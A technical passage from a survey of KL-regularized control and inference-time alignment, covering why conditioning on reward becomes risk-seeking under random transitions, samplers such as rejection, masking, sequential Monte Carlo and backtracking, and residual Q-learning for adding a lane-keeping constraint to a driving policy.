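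This policy is optimal only when the objective includes the KL penalty. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) illustrates this with a mountain race in which a runner chooses between a ridge path and a forest path. The ridge path forks, and one branch leads quickly to the finish while the other leads into a chasm. The forest path always reaches the finish, but more slowly, so its finish counts as optimal with probability 3/4 instead of 1. The reference policy chooses at random everywhere. The posterior policy takes the ridge only 40% of the time because the reference policy would fall into the chasm half the time, even though the posterior policy never takes that branch.

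Karwowski and Douglas call this mismatch incoherence. At β = 1, it is optimal under the KL-regularized objective. Always avoiding the chasm lowers the objective by log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the slower path lowers it by only 0.29. A runner who wants to win and doesn't care about resembling the reference would take the ridge.

### When the environment has luck of its own

Now suppose the outcome of an action is random. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.25 and otherwise gives nothing, so its average reward is 0.75. The reference policy picks each action half the time, and β is 1.

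We can sample from the posterior by running the reference and keeping each run with probability exp(r − 3). Out of 1,000 runs, about 500 are safe, and we keep 68 of them. Another 125 are risky runs that win, and we keep them all. The remaining 375 are risky runs that lose, and we keep 19 of them. So 68% of the runs we keep are risky, and 87% of those win.

An agent can favor risky actions, which produces the 68%, but it cannot discard losing runs while it is acting, which is what produces the 87%. Its risky actions will still win 25% of the time. The KL-regularized objective with the true odds weights the safe action by exp(1) = 2.72 and the risky one by exp(0.75) = 2.12, so the resulting policy takes the risky action 44% of the time.

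| Policy | Chooses risky | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Posterior's policy | 68% | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| KL-regularized optimum | 44% | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The posterior's policy does worse than the unmodified reference policy, and lowering β makes it worse still. At β = 0.1, the posterior's policy takes the risky action almost every time, while the KL-regularized optimum takes it 8% of the time.

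Levine traces the error to the formula for an action's value under the posterior, β log E[exp(V(s′)/β)], where E averages over the possible next states. With this formula, one excellent outcome can outweigh many bad ones. In the example, the risky action gets a value of 1.75, although its true average is 0.75. Levine calls the resulting behavior risk-seeking and warns that it can have disastrous outcomes.

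Hard constraints make the difference sharper. Suppose a robot arm has a fast motion that hits someone 10% of the time and a slow one that never does. Conditioning on no collisions multiplies the weight of the fast motion by only 0.9, because 90% of its runs survive the filter. If the reference used both motions equally, the conditioned robot still chooses the fast one 47% of the time, and one in ten of those motions still hits someone. Under the KL-regularized objective, the fast motion has an expected reward of minus infinity, so the robot never uses it. (If every motion carries some risk of a collision, no policy meets the hard constraint, and the designer has to settle for a limit on the collision rate.)

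### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's repair is to look for the closest distribution to the posterior among those that an agent can actually produce. These have the form

q(τ) = p(s₁) · Π π(a|s) · p(s′|s, a),

where τ is a trajectory. The policy π is free to vary, but the starting state and the transitions keep their true probabilities. Choosing the best approximation from a restricted family is called variational inference. When one writes out KL(q ‖ posterior), the transition probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel. Minimizing what is left is the same as maximizing the expected total reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference, summed over steps.

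The solution again works backward from the last step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],
V(s) = β log Σ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β),
π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

The agent still takes a soft maximum over its own actions, but it averages over what the environment does. V is the best KL-regularized return from a state, which is what soft value means in general. In the example, V is 0.88, while β log Z is 1.45. The gap of 0.56 is the divergence between the best achievable behavior and the posterior.

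After this repair, the linear equation fails when transitions are random. V is no longer β times the log of the desirability, so averaging exp(future reward/β) over runs of the reference policy doesn't give the correct value. An agent instead needs the soft value averaged over the possible next states, which usually means learning a value function or planning with a model of the environment.

The policy also depends on the direction of the divergence. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi et al., 2025) shows that minimizing KL(q ‖ posterior) gives the repaired policy, while minimizing KL(posterior ‖ q) gives the risk-seeking one. The second direction corresponds to the common method of collecting runs, keeping the successful ones and training a model to imitate them. In the example, this method trains a policy that takes the risky action 68% of the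 time. Karwowski and Douglas cite several studies that found the same failure in agents trained to act as if they were heading for a high return. The method is safe for text scored by a fixed rule, because the tokens fully determine the score.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) raises a separate objection to Levine's framework. According to Karwowski and Douglas, the posterior's probabilities don't reflect the agent's uncertainty about the effects of its actions, which matters when it still has to explore. Holding the dynamics fixed doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes the true dynamics are known.

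### Separate prices for the policy and the environment

Bhole and colleagues put the risk-seeking and repaired policies into one formula. They let the optimizer choose both a policy and an imagined version of the environment's transitions, and put a separate price on each. In terms of rewards, the optimizer maximizes

E[total reward] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference) − β_env · KL(imagined transitions ‖ true transitions).

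If the two penalty weights are equal, the solution is the posterior, and the linear equation for desirability holds. As β_env grows, the penalty for assuming better luck outweighs the benefit, and the solution approaches the repaired policy. If β_env is negative, the transitions are chosen to minimize the objective, so the agent prepares for worse luck than it will have. In the example, setting β_env to −1 lowers the share of risky choices to 33%. If the transitions are deterministic, any change to them has infinite divergence, so β_env has no effect.

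With an existing policy, a designer can use β to keep a robot close to its old behavior and β_env to separately control how cautious it is about randomness in the environment. In this formulation, linearity, estimates from runs of the unmodified policy, and exact combination of solved tasks all require β and β_env to be equal, so making the robot cautious means giving up all three. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) obtains linear equations for risk-averse control by replacing the KL divergence with a related family of divergences. However, its controller chooses the transition probabilities directly, so the result doesn't cover an agent facing randomness it can't influence.

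### Repeated conditioning and annealing

Developers often repeat the filter-and-imitate recipe, using each new policy as the next reference. With deterministic transitions, every round multiplies the probability of a trajectory by another factor of exp(r/β). After k rounds, the result matches conditioning once with β divided by k. In the mountain race, a second round raises the probability of the ridge from 40% to 47%, and so does halving β. Lowering β in this way is called annealing.

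Karwowski and Douglas prove that annealing is equivalent to repeated conditioning when transitions are deterministic, but not in general when they are random. In their counterexample, the two methods choose an action with probabilities of 25/61 and 7/17, which differ by only 0.2 percentage points. They also consider a method that keeps the original reference and adds a residual term to the reward, the log probability of each action under the latest conditioned policy. This method reproduces repeated conditioning with either kind of transition.

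The gap can be much larger. In the safe-or-risky example, a second round of conditioning raises the share of risky choices from 68% to 82%, while halving β raises it to 93%. Both methods move away from the safe action, which has the higher average reward. According to Bhole and colleagues, repeated conditioning converges on a risk-seeking objective, whereas repeating the repaired calculation converges on the policy with the highest average reward.

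In principle, a developer working with text can replace several rounds of filtering and retraining with a smaller β on the frozen model. This isn't guaranteed to work for an agent that uses tools or talks to people, because web pages change and people respond unpredictably.

### Agentic Monte Carlo

Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) apply the posterior to such agents in *Agentic Monte Carlo*. They aim to get the effect of reinforcement learning on models that developers can reach only through a company's interface, without access to the weights or the full set of token probabilities.

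The method runs N copies of the agent on the same task in parallel. Each copy has a weight, and a step from state s to state s′ multiplies that weight by

exp( V(s′) − V(s) + r(s)/β ),

where V here is the log of the desirability. The weight rises if the step has made future reward more likely than it seemed before. At preset points, the method draws a new set of N runs in proportion to the weights, so promising runs get duplicated and poor ones disappear. In an online shopping task with at most 10 steps, Hwang and colleagues did this once, at step 6. The weighted runs approach the posterior as N grows.

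Hwang and colleagues estimate V with a smaller open-weight model of 3 to 11 billion parameters, which they trained on runs of the frozen agent to predict the total future reward. The model predicts the ordinary average of that reward, not the log of its average exponential as the theory requires, but they report that this worked well compared with the more resource-intensive alternative.

They tested the method with 15 runs per task on shopping (WebShop), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and crafting items from recipes (TextCraft). The score is the highest reward among the 15 runs, so the fair comparison is with best-of-15, which runs the agent 15 times without resampling and keeps the best result.

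| Task | Agent | One run | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

In most rows, more of the gain comes from having 15 attempts than from the value model, which adds a modest amount. With GPT-5.1 on TextCraft, resampling made the result worse. Hwang and colleagues suggest the agent was already so good that the value model had little variety to learn from and removed some promising runs.

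In the theory behind the method, Hwang and colleagues explicitly treat the environment's transitions as part of the policy. They then prove that the posterior maximizes the KL-regularized objective over all distributions of state sequences, including those in which favorable transitions are more likely than they really are. When transitions are deterministic, the proof covers the policy an agent can carry out. But Hwang and colleagues also intend the method for tools whose responses may be random, and in that case the posterior includes the risk-seeking error.

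The error does no harm if someone can discard the unlucky runs. Suppose the safe-or-risky choice takes place in a simulator, and a user runs the reference 15 times and keeps the best finished run. The user then actually gets the prize of 3 more than 85% of the time. A coding agent can work like this, because it can try 15 patches in separate copies of a project and submit only one that passes the tests. An agent that sends emails or spends money can't, because it can't undo the effects of the other 14 runs. Discarding runs also doesn't help with a constraint on what the agent may do to other people, because every run has to satisfy it.

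Replaying the winning run doesn't solve this problem, because the environment may respond differently the next time. Hwang and colleagues suggest reducing the method's computation by training a smaller network to imitate it. In a random environment, that network would learn choices from runs where the environment happened to respond favorably, but it couldn't rely on getting the same responses when it acts.

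## Reweighting one step at a time

The tilted distribution is the right target for text scored by a fixed rule. The remaining problem is to sample from it with a frozen model, using a reasonable amount of compute.

### Drawing whole responses

The simplest method is still the filter, which is rejection sampling on whole responses. For a hard constraint, it takes 1/P drafts on average, where P is the probability that the reference complies. A chatbot that curses in 1% of its responses needs an average of 1.01 drafts per answer, so the filter adds almost no computation. The running example has a compliance rate of 20%, so it needs five drafts on average, and it takes 14 drafts to have a 95% chance that at least one complies. The average number of drafts is the exponential of the conditioned distribution's KL divergence from the reference.

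With a graded reward, the average number of drafts is exp(r_max/β)/Z, where r_max is the highest reward. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, describe both cases with one number, the sequence-level coverage coefficient:

C_seq = max over y of π*(y) / π₀(y).

This is the largest factor by which reweighting raises the probability of any response. In the running example it is 5 for the hard constraint and 3.2 for a reward of 1 at β = 0.5.

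Rejection sampling takes an unpredictable number of drafts and requires knowing an upper limit on the reward in advance. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a variant that avoids both problems by drawing a fixed number n of drafts and picking one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). The result is only approximate, but its divergence from the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For the running example at β = 0.5, the bound is 0.12 nats with ten drafts and 0.01 with a hundred. A fixed n can't guarantee a hard constraint, though. With ten drafts, all of them violate it 11% of the time.

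Both methods become impractical for long responses in which any token can break the constraint. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of a reference that generates H letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, with a constraint that forbids c. A draft complies with probability (2/3)^H, which is about one in 431,000 at 32 letters. Even if the sampler abandons each draft at its first c, it generates about 1.3 million letters per accepted response. Tossing a coin 32 times to choose between a and b samples from exactly the same distribution.

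### The exact next-token rule

The coin is cheap because it applies the constraint at every letter. In principle, every tilted distribution can be sampled this way. Let s be a prefix, t a possible next token, and z(s) the desirability of s, which is the expected value of exp(r/β) if the frozen model finishes the response. Under the tilted distribution, the probability that a response begins with s is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r/β) / Z over all responses y that begin with s. Each π₀(y) is π₀(s) times the probability of the remaining tokens, so the sum is π₀(s) · z(s) / Z. Dividing the value for the longer prefix (s, t) by the value for s gives

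π*(t | s) = π₀(t | s) · z(s, t) / z(s).

This is Todorov's optimal controller with prefixes as the states, and it favors tokens that lead to more desirable prefixes. Under a hard constraint, z(s) is the probability that the frozen model would complete s compliantly.

A sampler can evaluate the rule for every token in the vocabulary, or it can propose tokens from the frozen model and accept each with a probability proportional to z(s, t). In the second case, the average number of proposals per token is the action-level coverage coefficient,

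C_act = max over s and t of π*(t | s) / π₀(t | s),

provided that the sampler knows this number and scales its acceptance probabilities accordingly. In the letter example C_act is 1.5, so a 32-letter response takes 48 proposals on average. C_seq is 1.5 to the power of 32.

The sampler has to draw from these probabilities rather than search for the most desirable prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues show that beam search, which extends several prefixes at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones, can fail even with exact desirabilities. Suppose responses are strings of 20 bits and each response's weight is its reward. Every string that starts with 1 gets a reward of about 0.002, while a string that starts with 0 gets 1 if its last ten bits are all 0 and nothing otherwise. The average reward is about twice as high for strings that start with 1, so beam search drops every string that starts with 0,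 even if it keeps 512 prefixes, and gets only 0.002. Sampling from the probabilities gets the full reward of 1 about a third of the time.

### Masking forbidden tokens is not conditioning

Many systems enforce a hard constraint by masking. At each step, a checker finds the tokens that would break the rule, sets their probabilities to zero, and rescales the rest. Rohatgi and colleagues call this locally constrained decoding and describe it as the dominant method for generating constrained text. Every output complies, but in general the outputs don't follow the conditioned distribution.

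Suppose the reference picks X as the first token with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1. It then ends compliantly 10% of the time after X and always after Y. Neither first token breaks the constraint, so the mask leaves X at 90%. The exact rule gives X a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and Y a weight of 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, so the probability of X becomes 0.09 / 0.19, or about 47%.

| Method | Starts with X | Starts with Y | Divergence from reference (nats) |
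|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Masking | 90% | 10% | 2.07 |
| Conditioning | 47% | 53% | 1.66 |

Masking keeps the first token's probabilities unchanged but ends up further from the reference, because after X it forces a continuation that the reference would rarely choose. The same problem occurs in real text. If a sentence must avoid the letter e, a mask permits "All of a" and then forbids "sudden", so the model has to continue with something odd. The exact rule makes "All of a" unlikely from the start.

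Masking amounts to replacing the desirability with 1 for every prefix that hasn't broken the rule. This is exact when all permitted tokens have the same chance of leading to a compliant ending, as in the letter example, and nearly exact when violations are rare. Masking and conditioning both give each compliant response at least its reference probability, so the two distributions overlap by at least the compliance rate. Their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event, is therefore at most the reference's violation rate. For a chatbot that curses in 1% of its responses, the distance is at most one percentage point, assuming the mask never reaches a dead end. At a violation rate of 81%, as in the X and Y example, the bound is of little use.

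The same example is an exception to Rohatgi and colleagues' claim that C_act never exceeds C_seq. C_seq is 1/0.19, or about 5.3, but C_act is 10 because conditioning raises the probability of a compliant ending after X from 10% to 100%. Their main point still holds for long responses, where C_seq can grow exponentially while C_act stays constant.

### Learning the desirability

The exact rule is hard to apply because it requires computing z, an average over all continuations of a prefix, and there can be an enormous number of them. If the reference generates random bits and the constraint is a logical formula, computing z requires counting the completions of the prefix that satisfy the formula, a problem with no known efficient algorithm in general. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) proves that without guidance on partial responses,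 the computation needed for sampling can grow exponentially with length.

Developers therefore train a second, usually smaller network to estimate z while the language model stays frozen. They usually draw many responses from the frozen model, score them, and train the network to predict exp(r/β) from each prefix by minimizing squared error. The error is lowest when the prediction equals the average of exp(r/β) over responses that continue the prefix, which is the desirability. Zhu and Lu list other approaches. One trains the network to make its estimate for each prefix match the average of its estimates one token later. Another trains a classifier to tell prefixes of tilted responses from prefixes of ordinary ones and calculates the desirability from the classifier's odds.

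Using such an estimate in the next-token rule gives learned token-level guidance. This method generates a response in one pass, but a sampler that enumerates the vocabulary needs an estimate for every candidate token. Computing these estimates takes little compute if the network outputs them all at once, and much more if it has to process each extended prefix separately.

### How small errors add up

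Rohatgi and colleagues show two ways in which token-level guidance can go wrong with a reasonable-looking estimate.

In the letter example, suppose the estimate is exact except that it is 10% too high for every prefix that ends in a. The error never exceeds 10%, however long the response, but the sampler now chooses a with probability 52.4% instead of 50% at every step. In 100 letters, this adds about 2.4 a's, which is small next to the standard deviation of 5. In 10,000 letters, it adds about 238, against a standard deviation of 50. The total variation distance from the correct distribution rises from about 0.19 to about 0.98. This distance grows in proportion to the error times the square root of the length until it nears its maximum of 1. Every output still satisfies the constraint, so a compliance test would not reveal the problem.

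The second failure comes from an estimate that is one step late. Suppose the reference writes random bits, the reward is the fraction of 1s, and β = 1/H. The exact rule chooses 1 with probability 73%. Now suppose the estimate for each prefix is the true desirability of the prefix with its last bit removed. This estimate is always within a factor of two of the correct value, but it is the same whether the next bit is 0 or 1, so the sampler reproduces the reference exactly. The objective is then 0.50 instead of the optimal 0.62. A checker that detects a mistake only after the following token would cause the same failure.

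In both cases the estimates are inconsistent, because the value for a prefix differs from the average of the values one token later. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a consistent estimate avoids the amplification. Such an estimate is the exact desirability for a slightly different reward, so sampling with it gives the correct distribution for that reward. Training a network by ordinary regression doesn't guarantee that its estimates will be consistent.

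### Backtracking

The late estimate is still useful because it shows whether the previous bit was a good choice. A sampler that can delete tokens can use this information. Rohatgi and colleagues propose one called VGB, which generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling solutions to counting problems.

VGB moves between prefixes. With probability ½ it stays where it is, and otherwise it either deletes the last token or adds a new one. With ẑ for the estimate, the weights of these moves from prefix s are:

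- **Delete the last token:** ẑ(s).
- **Add token t:** π₀(t | s) · ẑ(s, t).

At the empty prefix, VGB can only add a token, and at a complete response it can only delete one. In the late-estimate example, when VGB moves from a prefix in the middle of the response, it adds a token 59% of the time if the last bit is 1 and 35% if it is 0. It therefore deletes 0s more often than 1s, although it is equally likely to add either.

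The walk corrects errors in the estimates. Multiplying the weights above by π₀(s) gives each link between neighboring prefixes the same weight in both directions. In the long run, such a walk visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete response y has only one link, with weight π₀(y) · exp(r/β) if the final score is exact, so complete responses appear in exactly the proportions of the tilted distribution. Errors at earlier prefixes affect how long the walk takes, but not these proportions.

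Rohatgi and colleagues assume that the final score is exact and every other estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, which holds for both of the failures above. Their bound on the number of steps needed for a total variation distance of δ grows as H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ), apart from smaller logarithmic factors. The walk may stop partway through a response, so one may have to repeat it about H times, for a total of about H³ steps. Making the walk stay longer at complete responses reduces the total to about H².

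A learned estimate may be accurate for most prefixes and badly wrong for a few. If its error is small on average over prefixes drawn from the tilted distribution, a weaker guarantee applies. After a number of steps that grows as H⁵, most responses drawn from the tilted distribution have a probability under VGB that is lower than their probability under the tilted distribution by at most a factor proportional to H.

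Standard regression doesn't ensure even this average accuracy, because it measures error on prefixes that the frozen model tends to write. The tilted distribution may favor prefixes that almost never appear in the training samples. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases where the estimate looks nearly perfect on the frozen model's prefixes, but no sampler that relies on it can find the wanted responses. A small absolute error isn't enough either. If one response in a billion complies, an estimate of zero everywhere is off by only a billionth at the start of the response.

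### What backtracking achieved in tests

Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with token-level guidance and other samplers on several tasks:

- **Letters.** They trained an estimate for the task that forbids c. VGB's outputs were closer to the correct distribution than those of token-level guidance, and its advantage grew with length.
- **Brackets.** They trained a small language model on 32-character strings of matched brackets, 80% square and 20% round, and then asked it to complete an unusual prefix of 16 round brackets. They trained the estimate on 10,000 completions. The alternatives generated blocks of 1 to 16 characters and chose among 2 to 32 candidates for each block. None of them beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.
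- **Python tests.** A model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. VGB's error in the distribution of test lengths was 69.8, against 92.2 for token-level guidance, with standard errors of 8.0 and 6.6. The share of distinct tests was almost the same, at 37.4% and 37.0%.
- **Avoiding the letter e.** The same model wrote 32-token English texts. Rohatgi and colleagues trained no estimate here, and simply assumed that each remaining token carried the same risk of breaking the rule. Across a wide range of assumed risks, a larger language model judged VGB's texts more coherent than those produced by masking.

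The last result is the most useful for someone adding a simple rule, because it required only a checker and one adjustable number. But the experiments used small models and short outputs, and most of VGB's benefits required extra computation. The tested version also stopped at the first complete response instead of running for a fixed number of steps. Stopping early saves time, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

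### Running weighted drafts in parallel

Sequential Monte Carlo, the method behind Agentic Monte Carlo, can also correct for imperfect estimates. For text, it extends N drafts token by token and resamples them according to their weights.

The weights can also correct masking. If tokens are sampled under a mask, each step's weight includes the total reference probability of the permitted tokens. In the X and Y example, 1,000 masked drafts include about 900 that begin with X and 100 that begin with Y. Only 10% of the probability after X is on permitted endings, so each X draft has a weight of 0.1 and together they have a weight of 90. The Y drafts each keep a weight of 1, for a total of 100. Drawing a draft in proportion to its weight gives X a probability of 47%, the same as conditioning.

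A developer also needs a score for unfinished drafts. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the method to make small models write sentences with a given grammatical construction. The score can be a hand-written rule, such as a bonus for words that signal the construction. The choice of score doesn't change the target distribution, as long as the score never eliminates a draft that could still succeed. A better score makes the weights less uneven, so fewer drafts are wasted.

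Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the total variation distance from the tilted distribution by

√( H² · C_act · (1 + D) / N ),

where D measures how far the estimates distort the distribution of prefixes. Doubling the length requires four times as many drafts to keep the same bound. Even with perfect estimates, the method can need a number of drafts that grows at least as √H, although token-level guidance would then need only one. The drafts compete for places whenever the method resamples them, which adds errors of its own. Golowich and colleagues remove this problem by accepting or rejecting each new token separately. But they also prove that with imperfect estimates, any method of this kind needs more drafts as responses get longer unless it looks ahead.

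To test the theory on a case with a known answer, Golowich and colleagues gave one model two different prompts. They treated its output for the first as the reference and its output for the second as the target, then calculated the exact desirability from the two sets of probabilities. With 32 drafts, sampling error increased as they made the desirability estimates worse. On most of the math problems they tested, the method found the correct answer more often than best-of-32, but less accurate estimates often gave better results. They suspect that an overconfident estimate removes bad partial solutions more effectively, even if it also loses some good ones. That is fine when any correct answer will do, but not when the aim is to preserve the reference's range of answers.

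Resampling can also leave many copies of the same draft. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds a step that proposes changes to each draft and accepts or rejects them in a way that preserves the target distribution. This restores some variety but takes more computation.

### Learnable Chernoff Baselines

A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills in many positions at each step, so a sampler can't list all the possible next states. The sampler can instead propose one and accept it with probability exp(v̂ − B), where v̂ is the estimated log desirability of the proposed state and B is an upper limit on v̂. If B has to be at least as high as the v̂ of the best possible state, the sampler rejects most proposals.

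*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces this fixed limit with one that depends on the current state. A learned baseline predicts how high v̂ is likely to be after the next step. If the current draft is mediocre, the baseline is low, so the sampler quickly accepts a proposal that is good by that standard. The developer chooses δ, the allowed probability that v̂ exceeds the baseline. Training then sets the baseline to match δ using a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the probability of extreme values. A smaller δ gives more accurate samples but requires more proposals.

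The method needs samples from the frozen model's individual steps, but not the model's probabilities or weights. It also needs an estimate of the desirability and some training for the baseline. Madhow and colleagues tested it on LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. One task was to write a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C. Each correct letter earned a third of a point. The compute figures below are relative to one unguided response, and the guided methods used a KL coefficient of 0.1.

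| Method | Average reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best of 2 | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Rejection with a fixed limit | 0.923 | 12.60 |
| Learnable Chernoff Baselines | 0.917 | 1.59 |

The baselines gave almost the same reward as the fixed limit with about an eighth of the compute. Their distribution of rewards was also closer to the fixed limit's than sequential Monte Carlo's was at every setting tested. The gain was smaller on a second task, polite refusals for prompts outside the training set. Best-of-2 raised the reward by 0.55 standard deviations using 2 units of compute, and the baselines raised it by 0.50 using 1.75.

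The method reduces the computation needed to use an estimate, but it targets the same distribution as token-level guidance, so it has the same errors that build up over many steps. In a test on a simple two-dimensional distribution, it matched rejection sampling with a fixed limit using 8% as many proposals, but both missed the true tilted distribution because the estimates were wrong.

### What each method needs and costs

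The right method depends on how often the reference complies, what the developer can score, and whether the exact proportions among compliant responses matter.

| Method | Needs besides the frozen model | Main cost | Effect of errors in the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response rejection | A score for complete responses | C_seq drafts on average | None, as it uses no estimates |
| Masking | A checker for prefixes | One draft | Wrong proportions, though every output complies |
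| Token-level guidance | Learned estimates | One draft, plus estimates for candidate tokens | Can grow with length |
| Learnable Chernoff Baselines | Learned estimates and a baseline | 1.1 to 5.5 times an unguided draft in tests | Can grow with length |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Estimates and an exact final score | N drafts, run in parallel | Shrinks as N grows |
| Backtracking | Estimates and an exact final score | About H² steps, one after another | Shrinks with more steps |

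If a chatbot already obeys the new rule 99% of the time, rejecting whole responses that break it is exact and needs no training. The other methods are worth considering when whole responses rarely comply but complying at each token is fairly easy.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) prove in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* that if estimates are only accurate to within a constant factor, any general method needs close to H² of them in the worst case. If the estimates are exact, H are enough for binary tokens. Backtracking therefore uses close to the minimum number of imperfect estimates, and sequential Monte Carlo can spread a similar amount of work over about H parallel rounds. The paper also shows that a sampler can use fewer estimates if it knows that the target belongs to a sufficiently small family of distributions, because each estimate then helps to rule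 out other members. But the algorithm has to go through the whole family, which is impractical for a family as large as the set of distributions that a neural network can represent.

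## Adding a constraint when the policy's original reward is unknown

The samplers above need only the frozen policy and a score for the new constraint, but they don't guarantee that the resulting policy still performs its original task well. For example, suppose a driving policy learned from recordings of human drivers, who cared about speed, safety and comfort in proportions that nobody wrote down. An engineer who now wants the car to keep to the right-hand lane can't simply train it on the drivers' reward plus a bonus for the right lane, because the drivers' reward is unknown.

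Li, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Q-Learning*, call this problem policy customization. The engineer has a trained policy π₀ and a new reward r_new, and wants the best policy for ω · r_old + r_new, where r_old is the policy's unknown original reward and ω is its weight. Li and colleagues avoid inverse reinforcement learning, which would estimate r_old from the policy's behavior, because the usual algorithms have to learn a reward and a policy together and can perform worse than plain imitation.

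### Replacing the reward with a log-probability

Suppose the old policy maximized its total reward plus a bonus for randomness, with a temperature T that sets how many units of reward one nat of entropy is worth. This is KL-regularized control with a uniform reference and β = T, so the policy has the form

π₀(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / T ), with Q(s, a) = r_old(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

where Q and V are the soft values of the old task. Taking the logarithm and solving for the reward gives

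r_old(s, a) = T log π₀(a|s) + V(s) − E[V(s′)].

The engineer can compute only the first term on the right, T log π₀. But in the sum of rewards over an episode, the V(s′) subtracted at each step cancels, on average, with the V(s) added at the next, so the only V term left is the value of the starting state. That value is the same for every new policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, and T log π₀ can replace r_old.

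For example, suppose the policy picks the left lane 60% of the time, the middle lane 30% and the right lane 10%, and the choice has no later consequences. At T = 1, the left lane's reward is log 6 ≈ 1.79 higher than the right lane's. With ω = 1 and the same temperature, a bonus of 1 for the right lane raises its probability from 10% to 23%. A bonus of 1.79 makes the right lane as likely as the left.

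In real driving, changing lanes now also affects which bonuses the car can collect later. Li and colleagues therefore learn a residual value Q_R, the soft value under the combined reward minus ω times the old soft value. It satisfies

Q_R(s, a) = r_new(s, a) + E[ T′ log Σ π₀(a′|s′)^(k/T′) · exp(Q_R(s′, a′)/T′) ],

where T′ is the new policy's temperature and k = ωT. The new policy is proportional to π₀(a|s)^(k/T′) · exp(Q_R(s, a)/T′). Neither r_old nor V appears in these formulas, so an engineer can learn Q_R with a standard value-learning algorithm by running the system and recording only the new reward.

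### When the result is KL-regularized control

If k = T′, the exponent on π₀ is 1, and the equation is the earlier soft-value recursion with π₀ as the reference and β = T′. This happens when the old reward keeps its full weight and the temperature stays the same. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) proves that training from scratch on the sum of both rewards has the same optimum as training on the new reward alone with a KL penalty toward the old optimal policy, as long as the dynamics, temperature and discounting are unchanged.

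The proof also covers an old policy that was trained with a KL penalty. Suppose a developer trained a chatbot using RLHF with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, and now adds a politeness reward with a coefficient of 0.1 for departing from the RLHF model. The optimum is the same as if the developer had trained the original supervised model on both rewards at once. If the second-stage coefficient is 0.2, the old reward counts twice as much as the politeness reward.

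If k and T′ differ, the objective is

E[total r_new] − k · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (T′ − k) · entropy of π.

*Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) extends the method to policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy's weights directly and are also used in RLHF. It keeps k and T′ as separate settings. A single KL coefficient would tie them together, so lowering it would give the new reward more weight and also make the policy less random. With separate settings, a developer can make the policy follow its old preferences more strictly than before. In the lane example, setting k/T′ = 2 squares the old probabilities, which raises the left lane's share from 60% to 78% when there is no bonus.

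Li and colleagues present their method as an alternative to KL regularization. When they added a KL penalty to the reward and used a standard algorithm, it failed to learn a simulated parking task. They suggest that staying close to the old policy in probability doesn't ensure that the new policy can still do the original task. This explanation is doubtful because the two objectives have the same optimum when their coefficients match. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest a different cause, because putting log π₀ into the reward also failed, even though it is mathematically identical to their method. In both failed versions, a network had to learn a value function that included a complicated log-probability. The residual method computes that part exactly and learns only the rest.

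### Keeping to the right-hand lane

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway. The basic reward favored driving safely and efficiently through traffic, and the new one favored the rightmost lane. They trained one policy by reinforcement learning on the basic reward and a second to imitate the first, then customized both without using the basic reward. For comparison, they trained a policy on both rewards together. In the table, a lane position of 0 means the car was always in the left lane, and 1 means it was always in the right.

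| Policy | Successful drives | Basic reward | Lane position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, original | 97.2% | 44.7 | 0.46 |
| Reinforcement learning, customized | 97.2% | 42.2 | 0.97 |
| Imitation, original | 96.0% | 40.0 | 0.50 |
| Imitation, customized | 93.0% | 40.4 | 0.99 |
| Trained on both rewards | 96.4% | 42.0 | 0.97 |

The customized reinforcement learning policy almost matches the one trained on both rewards, as the theory predicts. Both earn less basic reward than the original policy, so the loss comes from the lane preference itself. Customization worked less well for the imitation policy, whose failure rate rose from 4% to 7%.

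Another version left the policy frozen and searched ahead in the simulator before each move. Over 100 drives per policy, it reached lane positions of 0.96 and 0.99, with success rates of 98% and 97%. The search used a perfect model of the traffic, which a real car wouldn't have.

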